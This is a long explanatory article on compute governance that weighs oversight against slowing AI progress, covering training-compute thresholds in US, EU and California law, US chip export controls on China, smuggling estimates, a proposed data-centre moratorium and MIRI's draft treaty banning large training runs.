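# Should compute governance aim to slow AI progress or to provide visibility and oversight?

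## What is compute governance, and which two aims compete for it?

Compute governance means governing artificial intelligence through the computing power, or "compute", that it requires. Training and running advanced AI takes large numbers of specialised chips, so a government that knows where those chips are, or controls who gets them, can influence who builds AI, on what scale and under what rules.

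Some supporters of compute governance want governments to see what developers are building and to enforce safety rules on it. Others want governments to limit compute so that frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) advances more slowly or stops advancing. Both groups would start by counting the same chips, so people still disagree about whether a government can build the tools for oversight without also building the tools to slow AI progress.

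### Training, inference and chips

Developers make a model by training it: they run huge quantities of text, images or other data through a neural network and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs improve. Running the finished model, for instance to answer a question, is inference. Both come down to enormous amounts of simple arithmetic, which engineers count in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication. The total that goes into training a model is its training compute, and the sum is easy to do:

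training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds

An Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training. Twenty thousand of them, running at 40% of peak, perform 8 × 10^18 operations per second and take about 145 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. Analysts often convert other chips into "H100-equivalents" to add up the computing power of mixed fleets.

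*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is the standard reference on the subject. Its nineteen authors come from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), several universities and other institutes. They report that the training compute of notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010, while chip performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years. Most of the growth came from developers buying more chips, and large purchases of hardware are hard to hide.

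A single training run takes far more compute than a single inference, but a popular model answers so many questions that inference can use more compute in total. According to estimates from around 2021, inference accounted for 60% of machine-learning energy use at Google and about 90% of the machine-learning workload at Amazon's cloud business. A rule that covers only training therefore doesn't apply to most AI computing.

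### Why chips are easier to govern than code

Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make compute governable: detectability, excludability, quantifiability and a concentrated supply chain. They rate compute high on all four, and no other main input to AI high on any. Data is hard to detect and comes from scattered sources, algorithms are hard to detect or withhold, and engineering talent is hard to measure.

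Large AI data centres are detectable because of their size. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and only around 140 data centres in the 100-megawatt class existed in 2023. An owner could still bury a data centre or put it inside another industrial site. A bigger problem is that most large data centres hold ordinary servers, and satellite images of the roof don't show what the computers inside are running.

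Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Anyone can copy published data and algorithms at almost no cost, and nobody can recall them once they are out. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s, for example, and failed. Compute is also quantifiable, because a regulator can count chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth, whereas there is no good unit for engineering talent.

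The concentrated supply chain matters a great deal because it strengthens the other three. As of early 2024, one Dutch company, ASML, made all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to produce leading chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and Nvidia held over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs, the type of chip most used for AI. A few governments with jurisdiction over these firms could therefore regulate nearly the whole supply. Sastry and colleagues treat this concentration as a feature of the present market that could change.

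Most regulation deals with harmful uses of a product, but proponents of compute governance focus on chips because they think rules on use come too late for the worst cases. Once a model exists, a single copy runs on comparatively little hardware, and thieves or foreign states can run it in secret. Some harms, such as those from a design for a new pathogen, also spread well beyond the place where the model runs. The argument is strongest for models that need enormous compute to build. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary for GovAI, that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of the figure for models like GPT-4. A rule strict enough to catch a dangerous model of that size would also catch many harmless ones.

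The four properties do not favour oversight over slowing AI progress, because an official who can find, count and withhold hardware can inspect it or ration it.

### Visibility, allocation, enforcement

What governments could do with this handle falls, in the scheme of Sastry and colleagues, under three capacities.

Visibility is the ability to know who is developing or using advanced AI, and on what scale. One way to provide it is a "know your customer" rule for cloud companies, modelled on the checks that banks make. Most developers rent their chips, and the cloud company already records how many chips a customer uses, of what type and for how long, because it bills by the chip-hour. It can also see network traffic. A cluster doing inference exchanges data with the internet all day, while a training cluster mostly reads from local storage. The company could therefore report a probable large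 training run to a regulator without opening the customer's files. The drawback is that these reports would create a government database that rivals and foreign spies would want to read.

Allocation is influence over who gets compute, when and for what. The US National AI Research Resource, a public programme, provides computing time to researchers who work outside the big technology companies and struggle to pay market rates. Export controls also influence allocation, by restricting access to chips.

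Enforcement is the ability to prevent or respond to rule violations. For example, a government could require a developer to submit safety audit results before a cloud company provides chips for a large deployment. The cloud company could then cut off access if the developer later broke the rules. Sastry and colleagues want regulators to set the conditions, because cloud companies earn money by providing the chips.

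The authors concede that the capacities overlap. Withholding chips from a rule-breaker is allocation and enforcement at once.

### Slowing is on GovAI's list too

This paper covers ways to slow AI progress as well as oversight. It lists "Changing the overall pace of AI progress" as a use of allocation, and "compute caps", limits on the amount of compute that anyone may use, as a method of enforcement.

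Sastry and colleagues say compute policy can either speed up or slow down AI progress. Government support for chip factories has probably sped it up already. They list reasons others have given for slowing it: leading developers may be unable to protect their models from theft, capabilities may outrun safety research, and society may be unready to absorb the technology. They sketch two tools, a quota on chip production and a government reserve that buys chips and releases them gradually, and list serious drawbacks for each. They are wary of the general idea. They write that power over the pace of a whole technical field is something society "rarely entrusts to policymakers", and they leave open whether anyone should have it.

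The compute caps would be built into the chips. Training a frontier model means linking thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. A manufacturer could build chips that communicate at full speed within an approved group but very slowly with anything outside it. A small group would still be useful for research or commerce, but joining many groups into one training cluster would be too inefficient to be practical. Such chips did not exist in 2024. The cap would work as a licence if a regulator could authorise a larger group for a developer who had passed a safety review, and as a fixed limit on AI if nobody could.

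Sastry and colleagues prescribe no policy. They write that they "vary significantly" in their views on which of the mechanisms, if any, would be desirable. That is easy to believe, since several worked at OpenAI and another, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had signed the 2023 call for a pause. So the paper is better read as an inventory of what compute makes possible.

The GovAI researchers among them have leaned towards oversight, at least in tone. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, written a month later, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) neither endorse nor reject slowing. They give it two or three sentences, which begin with "perhaps" and suggest that governments could use a reserve of chips to adjust the pace of progress. They spend far more space on the dangers of compute governance itself, such as surveillance and abuse of power, and conclude that "some things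 are better ungoverned".

### The case for a limit

The call to slow down reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories, eventually more than 31,000, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols.

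The letter mentions compute twice. The signatories quoted OpenAI's remark that leading efforts might at some point agree "to limit the rate of growth of compute" for new models, and replied that this point had arrived. They also asked for new regulators to track "large pools of computational capability". This second request is for visibility in GovAI's sense, and the tracking would continue after the six-month pause.

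The letter gave no figure in FLOP, so its central term, "more powerful", was imprecise. The term describes what a model can do, which nobody knows for certain before training it. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days later, referred instead to models "larger than GPT-4". An inspector could check a model's size in advance, though OpenAI had not disclosed how large GPT-4 was. The FAQ also stated that the pause would not cover other AI research or systems already on the market.

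Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned of human extinction from AI for some two decades, thought this far too little. In an essay for TIME that same month, he called for governments to shut down all large GPU clusters and large training runs, then cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system and lower the cap each year. The cap has to fall because training methods keep improving. If developers learn to get the same result from half the compute, a fixed cap permits a model that it used to rule out. He also wanted governments to track every GPU sold.

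A register of every GPU resembles the international registry of AI chips that Sastry and colleagues list as a visibility mechanism. They would limit theirs to high-end chips, and perhaps to large operators, with privacy safeguards. Yudkowsky needs a register to enforce a prohibition. The records could be much the same in either case, but the proposals differ in what they allow by default. Oversight would let a developer who meets the conditions train a model of any size, whereas a ceiling would bar models above a set size, however careful the developer.

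Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone can write conditions that would make an AI system safe if met. Oversight depends on a regulator who can see a training run also being able to judge, in time, whether it is dangerous. Yudkowsky argues that nobody knows how to make a sufficiently capable system safe. If he is right, an inspector could not approve any such system. The signatories of the 2023 letter took a position between these two. They expected that safety protocols could exist and wanted progress to wait for them.

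By 2026 the milder version was called "pacing", which means deliberately slowing the advance of frontier capabilities without necessarily stopping it. An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" set off much of that year's debate. *America First*, an essay on whether the United States could do this alone, describes the purpose as giving alignment research, and perhaps the wider economy, time to catch up. (Alignment research is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.) The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, makes a similar case to the US and Chinese governments, arguing that efforts to keep AI under control lack time more than they lack chips, energy or capital.

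### Who wants AI to slow down?

Polls suggest that most Americans think AI is developing too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research survey of 2,140 US adults, conducted on 24–28 September 2026 with a margin of error of 2.9 points. In that survey, 64% said AI technology was developing too fast in the United States and 8% said too slow. Another 27% answered "about right", according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Majorities in both parties said "too fast", including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans.

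The result looks solid. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives 63% for "too quickly", 19% for "about the right pace", 2% for "too slowly" and 16% for "not sure" in a survey seven months earlier. The undecided seem to come from the "right pace" and "too slowly" groups, because the "too quickly" share hardly differs between the polls.

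Researchers' views on the pace of AI progress are less clear. In a University College London survey of 4,260 AI researchers (Tech Brew, 2025), 54% said that AI has more benefits than risks, 33% said that the two are roughly equal, and 9% said that the risks are greater. But someone can expect AI to do more good than harm and still want it to arrive more slowly. The answers may also be out of date, since they were collected in the summer of 2024, before reasoning models arrived. When 2,778 researchers were asked about pace in October 2023, they disagreed over whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity.

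Support for slower AI development also doesn't imply support for a cap on compute. The closest thing to a policy question is in a US survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), where nearly three-quarters of adults favoured slow, heavily regulated development and just under two-thirds favoured an immediate pause until developers prove their systems safe. The institute campaigns for such a pause, so its figures deserve some caution, and even these answers concern development in general and don't mention chips or FLOP. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast might want a cap on training compute, but might instead be content with safety audits or be mainly worried about jobs. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults wanted the government to give high priority to protecting workers, roughly as many as wanted it to keep AI under human control.

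## What have compute rules been used for so far?

Laws that set a threshold for training compute generally let developers exceed it, but those who do take on obligations to a regulator or the public, usually to provide information and do safety work. The main compute rules that aim to slow AI development are the US export controls on chips, which target China.

### Thresholds that trigger duties

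| Rule | Threshold | Duties above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 operations | Report training plans, security measures and safety tests to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents | Duties began August 2025, Commission's power to fine August 2026 |
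| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Safety protocol, ability to shut the model down, yearly outside audit | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 operations, with most duties only for developers with over $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework, report on new models, report critical incidents | In force since January 2026 |

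President Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government demand information from industry. Section 4.2 covered both current and planned training runs, and set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters also had to report if a cluster's peak speed reached 10^20 operations per second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. Running at 40% of peak speed, a cluster that size could perform 10^26 operations in a month.

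No model had reached the order's main threshold of 10^26 when Biden signed it, and almost a year later Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that no run had yet been that large. The Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports in September 2024, but President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department finalized the rule. So the US government learned that it could ask companies for this information, but learned much less about whether they would answer accurately. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, similarly concludes that reporting is administratively workable but that nobody has tested it against a company with something to hide.

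The EU threshold is ten times lower and applies to models already on the market. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the Commission presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because it has very many users, and can change the threshold. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26, because frontier training compute keeps growing while the legal threshold has stayed the same.

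SB 1047 came closest to restricting development. Before training began, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties. But the developer would have made the initial judgement about that risk, and the bill set no limit on model size. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it partly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

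A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has no shutdown or audit requirement. Developers must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The office's first public summary isn't due until 2027, so outsiders know little yet about what the state has learned.

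Regulators in both the EU and the United States have relied on developers' own figures. Ansari found that neither had an independent technical way to check whether a company had counted its compute correctly or disclosed every run. These laws therefore provide some visibility, but it depends on developers' honesty.

Regulators could also use a threshold to stop a training run. Belfield sketches how rules could move from requiring notification to requiring a risk assessment, and then to requiring advance approval, which a regulator could refuse. None of the four measures in the table goes that far.

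### What the count includes

For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it trains on. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training software works out how to adjust the weights. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that gives:

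6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is more than three times the EU threshold and about a third of the American ones. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, is almost exactly this size. A developer would need to train the same model on about 42 trillion tokens to reach 10^26.

"Mixture-of-experts" models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula should count only those. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold.

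Counts of training compute don't include inference. This matters most for reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer and usually do better on hard problems when they can write more steps. Two users can get quite different performance from the same weights, depending on how much inference they pay for.

The compute used in later stages of training is also easy to undercount. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempted solutions and the developer rewards the good ones, so much of the compute goes into generating text. SB 53 explicitly includes this stage in its compute total, and the preamble to the EU Act includes the generation of synthetic training data. A developer who applied the formula only to the original training run would report too little compute.

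### Does training compute predict risk?

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute predicts risk poorly. Her main evidence is that small models keep overtaking big ones. Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters, within a year of Falcon's release. Better data, fine-tuning and distillation (training a small model on a large one's outputs) all raise capability with little extra compute, as does letting a trained model use tools or reason step by step. Hooker also pointed out that scaling laws, the formulas that relate compute to performance, predict how well a model guesses the next token but are much worse at predicting when it will acquire a particular skill, let alone a dangerous one.

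She called the existing thresholds "shortsighted". If governments insist on using thresholds, she would prefer one that changes as the field does, combined with other measures of risk.

The best answer to Hooker is in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler had released two months earlier. They agree that compute is a crude proxy, and they want regulators to use it only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve closer tests. Regulators would then base the developer's obligations on the results of those tests. Compute suits this role because a developer can estimate it before training starts, an outsider can in principle check it, and small companies fall well below the threshold. Belfield adds that regulating dangerous capabilities would be more direct, but people often discover those only after training or even after release.

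Reasoning models have since strengthened Hooker's case. In September 2024, OpenAI showed that its o1 model improved at mathematics both with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think at inference. Four months later, DeepSeek's R1 roughly matched o1 on several mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek made R1 by training its V3 model further, which took about a twentieth as many chip-hours as training V3 had, so R1 also stayed well below the EU threshold. The research institute Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an older and generally weaker model.

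This leaves the filter argument only partly right. False alarms do little harm, since the developer of a harmless model above the threshold only has to do some paperwork and testing, but misses are more serious because a model below the threshold may never get the closer tests. R1 was a miss in this sense, whether or not it was dangerous. Still, the companies with the most capable models also tend to train on the most compute, so a threshold identifies most of the developers a regulator would want to talk to. That seems good enough for a reporting law, provided the regulator can also cover models below the threshold, as the European Commission can.

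Missing a powerful model would be a more serious flaw in a compute cap than in a reporting law, because the cap would allow the developer to build the model, while the reporting law would only leave the regulator uninformed about it.

### From a pause to a race

The United States first restricted AI chip sales to China in October 2022, five months before the open letter that called for a pause in training advanced AI systems. For a while, chip restrictions coexisted with shared concern about AI's risks. In November 2023, a month after the United States tightened the controls, the American and Chinese governments signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI at a summit at Bletchley Park, England.

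By early 2025 the mood in Washington had changed. Many people there took DeepSeek's R1 model as a sign that the American lead in AI was small. At the next major AI summit, in Paris in February, Vice President JD Vance told other governments that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and the United States declined to sign the joint statement. In July the White House titled its AI plan "Winning the Race".

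US policy on chip exports has changed course since January 2025. That month, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, amid protests from industry and allied countries, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the current controls, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In December 2025, Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful but older chip, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. A rule allowing case-by-case licences for these sales followed in January 2026, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

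The latest change, in November 2026, tightened the rules. Chinese companies had been renting advanced chips in data centres abroad instead of importing them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Suppliers also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion, unless the recipient is an American company. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. It also formally removes the AI Diffusion Rule, which no administration ever enforced.

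"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is around 750 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, 750 H100s would need more than a year to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10^26. A Chinese company can still rent enough chips for research or a modest product, but it can't train a frontier model in a useful time unless someone obtains a licence.

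This is probably the closest thing to a compute cap in any major economy's law, and whether it applies depends on where the customer is headquartered. The Bureau of Industry and Security openly states that it wants to undermine these companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips, but it has no such aim for American developers.

### Have the controls slowed China?

Export controls have not kept all the chips they cover out of China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* recounts that he had denied this for years. Huang said the diversion happened after Nvidia had sold its chips to computer manufacturers. A Justice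 Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company.

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. At typical prices, 140,000 chips would be worth a few billion dollars. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang valued the Chinese AI market at $50 billion in 2025 and called it "effectively closed" to American companies. Huang had reason to choose a large number, but if it is even roughly right, smuggling replaced only a small part of what Chinese companies would have bought.

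DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the 2022 rules, and its engineers found ways around the slower links between chips. So the controls did not keep a Chinese developer far from the frontier. Yet DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the chip embargo was. The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, though nobody can say by how much without knowing what they would have built with unrestricted access to chips.

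There is less reason to think that the controls slow AI as a whole, because they mainly change who gets the chips. ABC News notes that chip manufacturers have struggled to keep up with demand, so Nvidia can probably sell the chips elsewhere if it can't sell them in China.

That may be why they appeal to people who disagree about the pace of AI. In Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, says that sitting out the AI race "is not an option". Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, wants to rein in "unlimited development" of AI, but both senators want to keep advanced chips away from China.

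### Nvidia's objections

In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) accepts that America should get the best chips before anyone else and be able to buy more of them, but he objects to giving up the rest of the market. He thinks the country is best served if the world builds its AI on American technology, and at the hearing he argued for letting older chips compete abroad where the government permits it. Two days earlier, he had told House investigators that restrictions could give Huawei, China's leading chip designer, a protected home market to grow in. He compared this to how he thinks America lost its lead in 5G mobile networks.

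By contrast, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants no powerful chips or chipmaking equipment sold to China. Both men have commercial interests in the matter, since Nvidia would earn money from the sales and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

Sales of the H200 partly test Huang's argument. Washington licensed sales to China, but EconoTimes reports that they made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026, and that China's own restrictions kept Nvidia from selling everything its licences allowed. Beijing seems to want a protected market for its chipmakers whether or not Washington creates one. Huang could reply that years of American controls led Beijing to want one, and the sales figures can't show whether he would be right.

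Huang also objects on practical grounds, because Nvidia sells to manufacturers, who sell to data centres, who rent to customers that Nvidia may never deal with. He concedes that no company can stop smuggling alone. Nvidia has introduced software called Fleet Intelligence to help verify where its chips are, but he told senators that some customers and countries might refuse it.

### China's response

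The Chinese government treats the controls as an attempt to hold China back. A foreign ministry spokesperson called the November rule "typical economic coercion" and an overreach of American jurisdiction, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed, as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports.

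At home, Beijing has treated compute mainly as infrastructure to expand. A government plan from October 2023 set a target of 300 exaflops of national computing capacity by 2025, an increase of about half in two years. The government's limits on the H200 fit this policy because they steer demand towards Chinese chips. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public, some of which need a security assessment before launch. These duties don't depend on training compute, although Belfield mentions a draft for a Chinese AI law that would have used a compute threshold.

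## How would limits on compute slow AI, and how long would the effect last?

Export controls slow developers in one country. To slow everyone, governments could limit how many chips developers get or forbid training runs above a certain size. A supply limit affects inference as well as training, but it works slowly because developers keep the chips they already own. A ban on large runs takes effect at once, but someone has to check how developers are using their chips.

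### Restricting the supply of chips

The simplest supply limit is a compute quota, which caps how much AI computing power manufacturers may produce each year. Sastry and colleagues expect a quota to raise prices, which would hurt buyers who already struggle to afford compute. It would probably cut chipmakers' profits too, so powerful companies would keep lobbying against it. Manufacturers would also invest less in new factories, which take years and billions of dollars to build. Output might therefore stay low for several years after governments lifted the quota.

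Even a strict quota on chip production would only slow the growth of AI compute. Suppose the world's stock has been doubling every year, so that the latest year's production makes up half of it. If governments freeze annual production at that level and no chips wear out, the stock still grows by 50% in the first year, 33% in the second and 25% in the third. Developers could also keep making their largest training runs larger by moving chips from inference.

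Sastry and colleagues also describe a compute reserve. A government, or a group of them, would buy most or all of the leading chips at market price, then sell or rent them out at a pace it chose. Chipmakers would still sell everything they made, so they would have a reason to keep building factories. In one example, the government reviews progress every six months and decides that AI is advancing somewhat too fast for society to adapt. Buyers then get half of what they ordered in the previous six months. The government holds the other half for at least six months more, and could rent those chips out during that time for graphics or less risky AI projects.

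A reserve that held half of each chip order for exactly six months would slow growth in supply only briefly. If orders were steady, buyers would have a full supply again by the second six-month period, when they would receive half of the new order and the rest of the old one. If orders were growing, deliveries would lag behind but grow just as fast. To slow growth for long, the reserve would have to hold back more chips, or hold them longer, at every review.

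If governments bought chips and stored them to slow AI, they would need a lot of money up front, and the chips would lose value as better ones came out. The extra demand could push prices up, and the officials in charge would have great power over the industry.

### A moratorium on data centres

Some American politicians want to stop construction instead. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, would halt the building and upgrading of AI data centres in the United States. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", as well as any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts (enough for up to about 16,000 H100s) and has either liquid cooling or racks that draw at least 20 kilowatts each.

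The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly ended it. The laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before release, prevent AI from displacing workers, and protect communities from higher electricity bills and environmental damage. The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws.

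In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders calls the bill "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". That overstates its effect, since companies could keep training models of any size in their existing data centres. How much the bill would slow them depends partly on what counts as "upgrading", which it doesn't define. If replacing old chips with new ones counts, American AI compute would almost stop growing. If it doesn't, companies could get more compute from the same building with each generation of chips.

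The bill would provide little oversight of AI in the meantime. The Energy Department would publish quarterly reports on each data centre's electricity, water, noise and wages, but it wouldn't have to report the number of chips or what they are used to train.

*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), an Associated Press report on the PBS website, described the bill as unlikely to advance in either chamber. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June with nine cosponsors, according to her office's announcement, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

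### A ban on large training runs

The most detailed plan for limiting training comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead and other countries would join. They want to prevent anyone from building AI far more capable than humans until developers know how to do it safely, which they think could take decades.

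| What the draft covers | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, monitoring, and approval from both American and Chinese inspectors |
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model ("post-training") above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Registered and kept in monitored facilities |

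The ban would start at a tenth of the EU's reporting threshold and a hundredth of the American ones. By mid-2025, developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more compute than that. People could keep using those models but not modify them heavily. The treaty's technical body could exempt uses it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

The limit on clusters supports the limit on training. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, so 16 of them running at 40% of peak speed perform:

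16 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 = 6.3 × 10^15 operations per second

At that rate an unregistered cluster needs about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and five years to reach 10^24. Scher and colleagues get 7.3 days and two years under more pessimistic assumptions: 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chip's speed, and 50% utilisation. Someone with about $500,000 worth of chips could therefore pass the monitoring threshold in secret but would need years to reach the ban threshold. The drafters accept this because models trained with 10^22 FLOP have seemed harmless so far, and because inspectors would struggle to find clusters of fewer than 100 chips.

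Other campaigners have proposed similar caps. Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, co-wrote a draft treaty in 2023 that also set the ban at 10^24 FLOP, with safety duties starting at 10^21 FLOP and a yearly conference to review both thresholds. PauseAI, a protest movement, wants to stop the training of general-purpose systems more powerful than GPT-4 until developers can show they are safe. It has suggested 10^25 FLOP as one way to define such systems. MIRI's plan differs from these mainly in restricting research as well as training.

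### How much progress depends on more compute?

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a cap like MIRI's on training compute and says it would not pause AI development by itself, because data and algorithms would keep improving.

Published growth rates give a rough idea of how fast AI would progress under a fixed cap on compute. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the compute used in notable frontier training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. A common estimate is that algorithmic efficiency in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, improves threefold each year. Together, these gains have the same effect as multiplying compute by 13.5 every year. A fixed cap would leave only the threefold gain from algorithms, so progress, measured in doublings, would continue at about two-fifths of its earlier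 pace.

Post-training could raise that share. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an informal estimate from Anthropic that post-training adds a further threefold gain each year. If so, progress under a cap on compute would continue at about three-fifths of its earlier pace. These calculations hold only if researchers would find better methods just as fast with smaller training runs, and they may not.

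### How quickly would a cap wear out?

How long a fixed cap lasts depends on how fast algorithms improve. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold each year. The time it takes to close a gap is:

years = log(size of the gap) ÷ log(yearly improvement)

At those rates, a hundredfold gap would close in 4.2 years at the slow end and 1.1 years at the fast end. So if a dangerous model would take 10^26 FLOP today, developers could train it within a 10^24 cap after one to four years. MIRI's two thresholds are also a hundredfold apart, so after the same period a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22, and an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s could train it in 18 days.

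Governments could lower the cap every year, as Yudkowsky proposed in 2023, but they would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example in which training becomes three times as efficient each year, so a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need only about 1,000 in 2024. Eventually inspectors would have to watch home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if it were possible.

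MIRI would therefore restrict research too. The treaty would cover research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, improves AI chips, or develops training methods that avoid monitored facilities. Officials would monitor some of this research and ban the rest, while medical and other specialised work could continue. To check compliance, they would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. MIRI thinks this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, but it concedes that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". Barnett, who works at MIRI, thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need some restrictions on research.

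How urgent this is depends on the rate of improvement, which nobody knows well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models trained with similar amounts of compute and finds yearly gains of 0.1 to 1.6 units on its capability scale, with a median of about 0.4. The 60-fold figure is probably due in part to copying, since a developer who is catching up can train on a stronger model's outputs.

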